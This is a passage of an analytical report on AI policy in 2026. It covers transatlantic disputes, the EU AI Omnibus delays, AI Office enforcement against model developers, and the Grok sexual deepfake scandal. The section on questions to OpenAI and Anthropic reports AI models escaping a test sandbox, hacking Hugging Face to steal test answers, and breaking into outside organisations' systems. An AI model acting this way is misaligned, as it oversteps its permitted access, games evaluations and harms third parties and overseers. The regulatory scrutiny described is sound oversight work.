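Kratsios came close to Macron on one point, the need for public trust. He called adoption the "critical bottleneck" for AI and said a lack of public trust was one of two main things limiting it in America. To earn that trust, he said, "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest are necessary". The administration wanted a national framework that "protects children, prevents censorship, respects intellectual property" and safeguards workers and communities.

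This is much the same mechanism that Macron's claim that safe spaces win depends on, though he did not explain it. If Kratsios was right about trust, he disagreed with Europe about which protections are worth the burden they impose and who should write them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made the European version of the argument at the same summit, in NDTV's *"Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored": Senior EU Official On AI* (2026).

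Child protection was the easiest issue to agree on. Even in his attack on the Digital Services Act, Vance accepted that stopping "a predator from preying on a child on the internet" was a legitimate aim, which he contrasted with keeping adults from opinions that a government considers misinformation. Washington had therefore already accepted, at least in principle, the aim of child protection that Macron chose for the G7, but not his demands about hateful speech.

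### The American position from September to December 2026

The United States repeated its case at a G20 innovation meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. Kratsios asked Elon Musk on stage what foreign governments should and shouldn't do. According to Axios' *EU tech chief*, Musk replied that new things "must be default legal as opposed to default illegal", and that in the EU they were generally illegal by default, which slowed progress.

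This is mostly wrong as a description of the AI Act, since most AI systems need no approval before sale. It fits the high-risk rules best, because makers of high-risk systems have to show compliance before selling them. However, he was talking about European regulation in general, and his companies also make cars and satellites.

Virkkunen, who spoke after him, told Axios that the two sides often dealt with "very similar concerns", but that in the United States the safeguards were "coming via court cases" and, increasingly, state laws. "I don't see that this is so like black and white," she said.

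A good deal of evidence supports her view. New York passed a law in December 2025 on safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful models, subjects the AI Act also covers. The family of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death. Raine, who was 16, had talked about suicide with ChatGPT before killing himself, according to the Irish Examiner. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the family sued. The federal government had also developed a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models before release, which could give officials access for up to 30 days. Altman told Axios that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model and that the process was voluntary, but "we of course did it."

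These safeguards are not equivalent to the AI Act, though. A court usually acts after someone has been harmed, and a settlement with one company doesn't bind its competitors. The White House does not plan to publish its review framework, so outsiders can't tell what officials look for or what happens if they find it. The administration was also still trying to stop states from writing the laws that part of Virkkunen's argument depends on. She was right that the concerns had converged, but the legal obligations had converged much less. Europe was somewhat behind too. Virkkunen said the EU was still working on its own blueprint for testing models before release and was discussing it with G7 partners.

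President Trump's own position was harder to follow. In October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under his director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

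On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, has him opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist regulation" in the same sentence. The two words sound fairly alike in a speech, but opposing all robust regulation would also mean opposing a strong federal law, whereas opposing globalist regulation repeats what Kratsios said in New Delhi.

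"Globalist" seems more likely, because it matches the administration's usual language and doesn't contradict his remark about guardrails. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also read his remarks as a rejection of global rules, and contrasted him with Chinese President Xi Jinping, who called for AI to stay under human control. But Trump added that he opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, which is broad enough to cover the AI Act whichever word he used.

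The US government was stricter about who could use American chips. Business Standard reported that, days before the speech, the Commerce Department had issued a rule that would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences for exports of advanced AI chips. The aim was to keep China and other adversaries from using the chips remotely. Nine months earlier in New Delhi, Kratsios had praised Trump for repealing the previous administration's limits on AI exports, which Kratsios said had put partner countries in a "second tier".

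## The AI Act in 2026: some duties delayed, others enforced

Macron told his audience in New Delhi that Europe was "not blindly focused on regulation". He could have cited as evidence the Commission's proposal, made exactly three months earlier, to postpone the most expensive part of the AI Act. The EU postponed that part in July 2026. But six days after the postponement took effect, the AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, and by the autumn it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers.

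### France's lobbying, 2023 to 2025

The French government had been trying to lighten the AI Act since before the EU adopted it. In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations between the Parliament and the member governments, Reuters reported on a joint paper by France, Germany and Italy about foundation models, then the usual term for what the law calls general-purpose AI models. The three governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models. Developers would publish a short description of each model's abilities and limits. Despite the word "mandatory", they would at first face no sanctions for breaking the code.

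The argument behind the paper was reasonable. A developer cannot foresee everything that customers will do with a model, and binding duties might have burdened Mistral, then only a few months old, before it had much income. But if the developer has no duties, the work of dealing with a model's faults falls on the companies that build products on the model, which are often smaller and usually can't inspect or retrain it. Critics also pointed to Cédric O, Macron's digital minister until 2022, who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and campaigned publicly against strict rules. His role did not make the argument wrong, but it made French policy hard to distinguish from Mistral's interests.

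France mostly lost in December 2023, when the negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models, with safety duties only for the largest. A few days later, Macron complained that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent", the Financial Times reported. His government held out until 2 February 2024, when the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

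In 2025 the debate shifted from the law's content to its timing. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." On 18 November, at a digital sovereignty summit in Berlin, the French and German governments called for a 12-month delay to the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission published its own proposal the next day. The Berlin statement cannot have prompted the proposal, which must have been drafted well before the summit, but the Commission knew by then that the governments of the EU's two largest economies would support a delay.

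So when Macron defended European regulation in New Delhi, he had already asked for a large part of it to be delayed. The two positions are compatible, since a person can support a law and think its timetable unrealistic. His request for a delay helps to explain why he praised Europe as a "safe space" without mentioning the AI Act.

### From proposal to law in eight months

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) was part of a larger package that would also change the GDPR and other digital laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers separated the AI part and hurried it through so that it would take effect before 2 August 2026, when most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The rest of the package was still under negotiation when the AI part became law.

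The Commission had first proposed that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start six months after it confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, and those for AI in products twelve months after, with a final deadline for each. Parliament and the governments kept only the final deadlines. Companies can now plan around fixed dates, but the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

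Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, and its negotiators reached a deal with the member governments early on 7 May. In its announcement, Parliament promised easier compliance while keeping the law's "main provisions and risk-based approach". The European Parliament (2026) approved the final text on 16 June, and the governments approved it on 29 June. The AI Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The process took eight months, compared with about three years from proposal to adoption for the original AI Act. Even so, companies preparing for August did not have legal certainty about the delay until the last week of July.

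### What the AI Omnibus changed

| Rule | Start under the 2024 law | Start after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV sorters | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
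| Chatbot notices and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The stand-alone systems have the longest delay, 16 months, so protection is delayed most for job applicants, students, borrowers and migrants.

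The AI Omnibus also makes some permanent changes. Small and medium-sized companies, with fewer than 250 employees, already had lighter paperwork. Much of the same treatment now extends to "small mid-caps", which can have up to 749 employees. Both groups may use a simplified form for technical documentation, and regulators must accept a quality management system proportionate to the company's size. White & Case note that these companies must still meet many of the same substantive requirements, but can show more easily that they do.

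The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also benefits manufacturers. Under its new definition, AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger somebody. A program that adjusts a lift's waiting position to save time would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, while one that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would not. Machinery is no longer covered by the main high-risk regime. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's separate law on machines, to apply by 2 August 2028. For medical devices, toys and similar products, the Commission can set aside AI Act duties that duplicate equally strict ones in other laws.

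The EU also softened a rule that affected nearly every company using AI. Since February 2025, the rule had required employers to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Employers must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

Most of the AI Omnibus makes life easier for companies, but it is not simply deregulation. The Commission had proposed that makers no longer have to register a system in a sensitive area if they consider it harmless, for example because it does only a preparatory task. Parliament and the governments kept this requirement but shortened the form. They also cut the extra time for marking AI output from six months to four. The AI Office gained more authority over AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model and over AI inside the largest online platforms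 and search engines.

### A recruitment-software firm's old and new dates

Under the 2024 law, a firm with 40 employees that sells a program for ranking job applicants by their CVs, for example, had to meet the high-risk requirements by 2 August 2026. It now has until 2 December 2027. Employers who use such a program also get the extra 16 months to meet their own duties.

The requirements are mostly the same, and White & Case advises clients that the delay "does not materially reduce the work required". Small firms can use a simplified form and a lighter quality management system, which might reduce the cost that worried American critics of the law.

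Earlier dates apply if the firm's program has either of two other features. If it includes a chatbot that interviews applicants, the firm has had to make sure since 2 August 2026 that they know they are talking to a machine. If it guesses applicants' emotions from their faces or voices, the firm has been breaking one of the original bans since February 2025, because the Commission's guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace.

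If the firm launches the program in October 2027, it can keep selling the same version after the new deadline of 2 December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. If it launches in January 2028, it must comply from the first sale. Lawmakers stated in the preamble to the AI Omnibus that one unit lawfully on the market before the deadline is enough to cover later units of the same type and model.

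This gives firms an odd incentive to launch early and then leave the product alone. For software, the exemption may not last long, because a firm that replaces the underlying AI model after the deadline has probably changed the design significantly and would then have to comply in full. Whether smaller updates count is open to dispute. But every month of delay allows more systems onto the market under the exemption, so the postponement will still have effects after December 2027.

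Applicants still have some protection in the meantime. The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by a machine, and discrimination in hiring is illegal whether or not a computer is involved. But unfair treatment is hard to prove when nobody can explain the program's score.

A public employer, such as a city council, would also have to assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before using the program, again from 2 December 2027. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission was taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. If the final version follows promptly, the delay will give these employers most of a year to learn how to use it.

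### Missing standards and industry pressure

The official reason for the delay was that neither the standards nor the regulators were ready. The AI Act sets requirements in general terms. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", for example, but the law has no formula for deciding whether a set of old CVs meets that test. Technical standards are supposed to explain how to meet the requirements. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to devise its own method, which the regulator may reject.

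The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and by October 2025 they were aiming for late 2026, after the high-risk rules were due to start. Parliament and the governments wrote in the preamble that the delay had made compliance "heavier than expected" and that keeping the old date could raise costs significantly.

Most member states also missed the August 2025 deadline to tell the Commission which office would be their single contact point for supervising AI. Only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that draws on a European Parliament briefing. If the rules had started on time, enforcement would have varied from country to country or been absent.

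In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions instead called the coming package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Much of their anger was about proposed data protection changes that are not part of the AI Omnibus, but they also objected to weakening the AI Act.

The timing partly supports the critics. The standards had already missed their deadline when Regnier ruled out a pause in July 2025, and less than five months later the Commission proposed one. In between, European companies kept lobbying, France and Germany moved towards a delay, and the American government continued to attack EU digital rules. But the standards also slipped further during those months, so the timing alone doesn't show why the Commission changed its position. Political pressure and the late standards probably both contributed.

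Late standards are a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules, and it would be hard to defend fining a small company for failing to meet unfinished standards. But the EU softened the duty to train staff, narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery to another law because of complaints about cost and overlap, some of them fair, not because the standards were late. The delay also enlarged the exemption for systems already on sale, which was avoidable. Lawmakers could have postponed the rules and still required every such system to comply by a later date, as the 2024 law did for those intended for public authorities.

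The AI Omnibus is strong evidence for Macron's claim that Europe is not blindly attached to its rules, because the EU postponed rules when preparations for them had gone badly. It is weaker evidence for his claim that Europe is a safe space, because the EU postponed the protections that ordinary people are most likely to need.

### How the AI Office can act against a model developer

The rules for general-purpose AI models kept their original timetable. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the AI Office could only "engage informally" with developers before 2 August 2026, but could compel them after that date.

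Its powers build on one another:

1. The AI Office can demand documents and information, such as a developer's test results or its plan for preventing theft of the model.
2. If the answers are inadequate, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The developer must provide access, which can extend to the source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.
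3. It can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.
4. The Commission can impose a fine, after giving the developer a chance to respond. The developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

A developer can also be fined at the earlier stages. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request or blocking an evaluation is punishable even if the model turns out to be safe. Without this rule, a company with something to hide might benefit from refusing to cooperate.

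The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explained to clients. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. Below a turnover of €500 million, where the two limits are equal, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover the smaller the developer is. The 2024 law capped small companies' fines at the lower of the two limits for breaches involving AI systems, but not for fines on model developers.

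These are maximums, and the Commission must consider the seriousness and length of the breach. A company spending tens of billions on data centres could survive a €600 million fine. The power to withdraw a model may be the stronger threat, because losing access to a market of 450 million people would probably worry the company more.

The AI Office intends to start with technical talks rather than threats. The European Commission calls such talks with developers "a first tool of choice" and says that, in this respect, "nothing changes in August". Talks have advantages because the companies know far more about their models than the officials do, and a developer may fix a problem faster in a conversation than in a lawsuit. But the talks could also continue for months without a result.

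France's 2023 paper would have left the Commission with little more than such talks, at least at first. Macron's government opposed the binding duties that are now the legal basis for every demand the AI Office makes of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A small office and its first requests

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is a small staff to check the work of companies with thousands of engineers. Lawmakers seem to have been worried about this. They wrote in the preamble to the AI Omnibus that the Commission should give the office enough money and permanent expert staff, but the preamble does not create a budget.

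A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that suspect the developer of a model they build on of breaking the rules. Both could be valuable because the office is unlikely to find every problem itself.

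On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI developers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each letter was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than that suggested. Developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their safety duties.

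The office has more than 30 companies to question and about 40 people in its safety unit, or little more than one person per company. Checking whether the companies' documents are true will be harder than collecting them.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office already had two serious incidents to investigate by the time the requests went out. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. The Next Web reported that they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

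These are close to the "loss of control" risks that American critics of European rules had called speculative. They also showed how little the EU could monitor directly. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began. The companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question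 was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

The Commission also sharpened its public language. On 11 September Regnier, the spokesman who had ruled out a pause the year before, said it was "high time" for the developers to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also said that the AI Act was "fully enforced", which was not true because the EU had postponed the high-risk rules less than two months earlier.

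It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to models that escape from a testing environment, a question Euronews raised in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the lab incidents.

The Commission has at least two possible answers. First, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's *development* as well as its sale or use. That wording would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before a model's launch. Second, the exemption ends when a model goes on sale, so a company would find it harder to rely on the exemption for a model that customers in the EU could already use. Cornelißen reported that the Commission would not comment on which model versions were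 available in the EU.

The exemption has a sensible purpose, because regulators should not have to approve every laboratory experiment. It is much harder to justify when an experiment breaks into another company's computers. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the Act would start to apply to dangerous AI only after the most dangerous stage of testing, and the EU would probably have to amend it again.

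On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, and the dpa-AFX news agency story *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. In November, four months after the first incident, the Commission asked for more. Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, wrote that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

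In an open letter that Uuk summarised, several research and campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also said that the strictest safety duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on test results and the computing power used in training. The AI Office would need more staff to do this.

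*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission was still studying the two companies' answers and could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

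## Grok and the sexual deepfakes of children

Six weeks before Macron promised in New Delhi to protect children from "digital abuse", Elon Musk's chatbot Grok generated large numbers of sexual deepfakes on the social network X. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same summit that "no child should be a test subject for unregulated AI", the Irish Examiner reported. His warning fits Grok's image-editing feature, because its owner corrected the worst faults only after the public had found them.

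### What happened on X

xAI, Musk's AI company, develops Grok and at the time also owned X. Grok has its own account there, which posts the images it makes where anyone can see them. In late December 2025 users began having it turn ordinary photos of real people, mostly women but also children, into sexual images.

In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. They had AI models classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. Interest had jumped on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

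People could make sexual deepfakes long before Grok, but mostly on obscure websites. One of the largest forums for them held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok made such images easy to produce and published them on a major social network.

X first responded on 8 January by limiting Grok's image-making on the platform to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but subscribers kept the feature for another six days. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. But Conger and colleagues found that the new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok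 continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on the website.

xAI had not invested much in preventing this. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, as Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes, while an estimated 83.5 million people were using Grok each month by the end of the year.

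### The estimate of 23,000 images of children

The Irish Examiner wrote that Grok had generated "tens of thousands of sexualised images of children". The number almost certainly comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, they classed 12,995 of these as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. They identified 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children.

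The 101 images are about 0.5% of the sample. Applying that share to 4.6 million gives about 23,000, or one every 41 seconds. Because the sample contains so few cases, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The CCDH's total depends more on how it defined its categories than on sampling error. It counted a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so the total includes images that the criminal law might not class as child sexual abuse material. Its researchers also did not examine the original photos or users' requests, or determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. They therefore could not tell how many of the images showed a real child, or how much Grok had changed each picture.

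Some later accounts leave out these limitations. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but 23,000 is the middle of the CCDH's estimated range, not the minimum, and the CCDH was counting a wider category of images.

Other researchers confirmed the scale. Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on one day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The count by Conger and colleagues works out at about 8,300 an hour and the CCDH's at about 11,400. These figures are reasonably close, given that the studies covered different days and used different definitions. The number of children is less certain. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2% of more than 20,000 images showed people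 who looked 18 or younger. That is four times the CCDH's share, but it counts 18-year-olds, does not separate sexual images from innocent ones, and relies on an AI model to guess ages.

Holyrood reported that 29 of the CCDH's 101 images of children were still public on 15 January, the day after X announced its second set of restrictions on creating new images.

### The survey behind the 1.2 million

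The Irish Examiner also cited research in which at least 1.2 million children said that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, did the research with Interpol and ECPAT, a network against child sexual exploitation.

According to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), interviewers in each of 11 countries surveyed about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 who used the internet, and about 1,000 parents or carers, in households chosen to represent all or nearly all of the country. Researchers then applied the rate found in each country to its population of children online. The 1.2 million is therefore a projection from the answers of probably a few hundred children at most, not a count of cases reported to the police or to platforms.

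In some countries the rate was one in 25. In a sample of 1,000 that is about 40 children, so the margin of error is a little over one percentage point either way. Mistaken or missing answers could distort the estimate more. Some children will not know that a deepfake of them exists, or will not tell an interviewer, which lowers the estimate. Others may have repeated a rumour, which would raise it. UNICEF's "at least" implies that undercounting is the larger error, which is plausible but hard to prove.

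The surveys almost certainly ended before the Grok scandal, since UNICEF published the results on 4 February. They therefore provide little evidence about Grok, but they show that the problem is much older and wider than one chatbot.

### Investigations in Europe

French prosecutors were the first to act, adding the images to an existing investigation of X after two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, contacted them on 2 January. The prosecutors noted that the offence carried up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. On 3 February police searched X's Paris office with Europol, the EU's police agency. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) adds that the investigation also covered Holocaust denial by Grok and the promotion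 of far-right content.

Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In France that step means judges see serious evidence against a suspect, but it is not a conviction and does not always lead to a trial.

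*Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported that in August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for it in a forthcoming book about her fight with Musk. A prosecutor who publishes a book about an open case makes it easier for the suspect to call the case political.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened the data protection inquiry in the week of the New Delhi summit. The Irish regulator was responsible because X has its European base in Dublin. Kapoor attributed the inquiry to "the European Union's data privacy watchdog", but the EU has no single regulator of that kind for companies. The GDPR applies because a photo of an identifiable person is personal data, and a company needs a legal basis for altering it.

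The European Commission had opened its own case in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to look for and reduce serious risks in their services. Vergnolle found that X had not mentioned Grok in any of its three published annual risk reports. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Even if Grok's app and website are separate products, as X might argue, that would not excuse leaving out the Grok account that posts on X itself. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December.

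The Commission had already fined X €120 million in a separate case in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported that the US government would join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine. Marsh, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that X had also blocked the group's research on such images.

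### India, Britain and the United States

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States also opened investigations in January, according to Conger and colleagues. India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks, a crude measure but faster than anything the EU did.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an inquiry into X. In October it warned the company that it still had serious concerns about illegal hate and terrorist content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) linked the warning to the Grok inquiry, though the warning did not settle the question of deepfakes.

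On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had bought xAI in February. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), summarising a Wired report, says the two states accuse the companies of choosing weak safeguards to attract users to a product that was behind its rivals. They also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the American centre for missing and exploited children, which could not act on 90% of them. Clubic reported that SpaceX had estimated the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

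### The AI Act's ban on sexual deepfake systems

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Omnibus contained no ban on such systems. Parliament pressed for one after the Grok scandal.

The European Parliament and Council wrote the ban in two parts. The first covers AI systems that create or alter lifelike pictures, video or sound of a recognisable person, if the result exposes the person's intimate parts or depicts explicit sexual activity and the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second covers child sexual abuse material, where consent is no defence. It has exceptions for work such as police investigations and safety testing.

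A provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the ban in either of two cases:

1. The provider intends the system to make such material.
2. The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and repeatable result, without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The second case is the important one for Grok, since xAI could say that it never meant Grok to make these images. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the lawmakers' explanations, lists possible safeguards, including removing harmful material from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on complaints. It also says that safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider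 can therefore escape liability for an occasional failure, but not for a filter that users routinely get past.

The ban also covers anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make such material. It does not cover private individuals, because the AI Act exempts personal, non-professional use, but making a sexual deepfake at home may still be a crime under national law.

Based on what happened in January, xAI would probably have failed the second test. But the ban would have covered only some of the images Grok made. The lawmakers excluded realistic images of partly nude adults whose intimate parts are covered, and many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis or underwear. The EU's definition of child sexual abuse material centres on sexually explicit conduct and sexual organs, so it might not cover some of the images in the CCDH's count of children either.

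The AI Office enforces the ban when the AI is built into a platform as large as X. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the office can carry out inspections and impose continuing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The lawmakers expect officials to start from the platform's risk reports under the Digital Services Act, but X's reports left Grok out, so officials would have had no report on Grok to start from.

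The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution was asking users to confirm consent by ticking a box or clicking through a warning, which is unlikely to count as reliable proof. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a picture of a person who does not exist, and none refused it because of its content. The ban protects only identifiable people, so the test does not prove a breach, but nothing suggests that the sites could distinguish real people from invented ones.

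The first morning is too early to judge the ban, but the Commission had at least begun to look beyond the sites themselves. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that on the same day the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms.

### Users' responsibility and free speech

Besides the "zero tolerance" statement, the companies' main defence has been that users are responsible for what they make. In July xAI sued a user for allegedly getting around Grok's safeguards to create illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu* treats the lawsuit as an attempt to present xAI as the supplier of a neutral tool, in preparation for lawsuits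 from victims.

The defence is partly right, because a person who sets out to make such an image deserves punishment. But xAI's model made the images and Grok's account published them, so xAI did more than supply a tool. Millions of images in nine days are also too many to be the work of a few determined people defeating good safeguards.

Musk also accused the British government in January of looking for an excuse for censorship. A more serious free-speech objection is that automatic filters judge context poorly, and a company that faces a fine of 7% of its turnover may block satire, art or medical images to be safe.

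EU lawmakers answered this by keeping the ban narrow. It excludes cartoons, nude images of unidentifiable people, and images whose subject has consented, and it requires only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose products. Companies may still block too much, but people mostly lose the ability to make realistic nude pictures of others without their consent, and such pictures have little value as speech.

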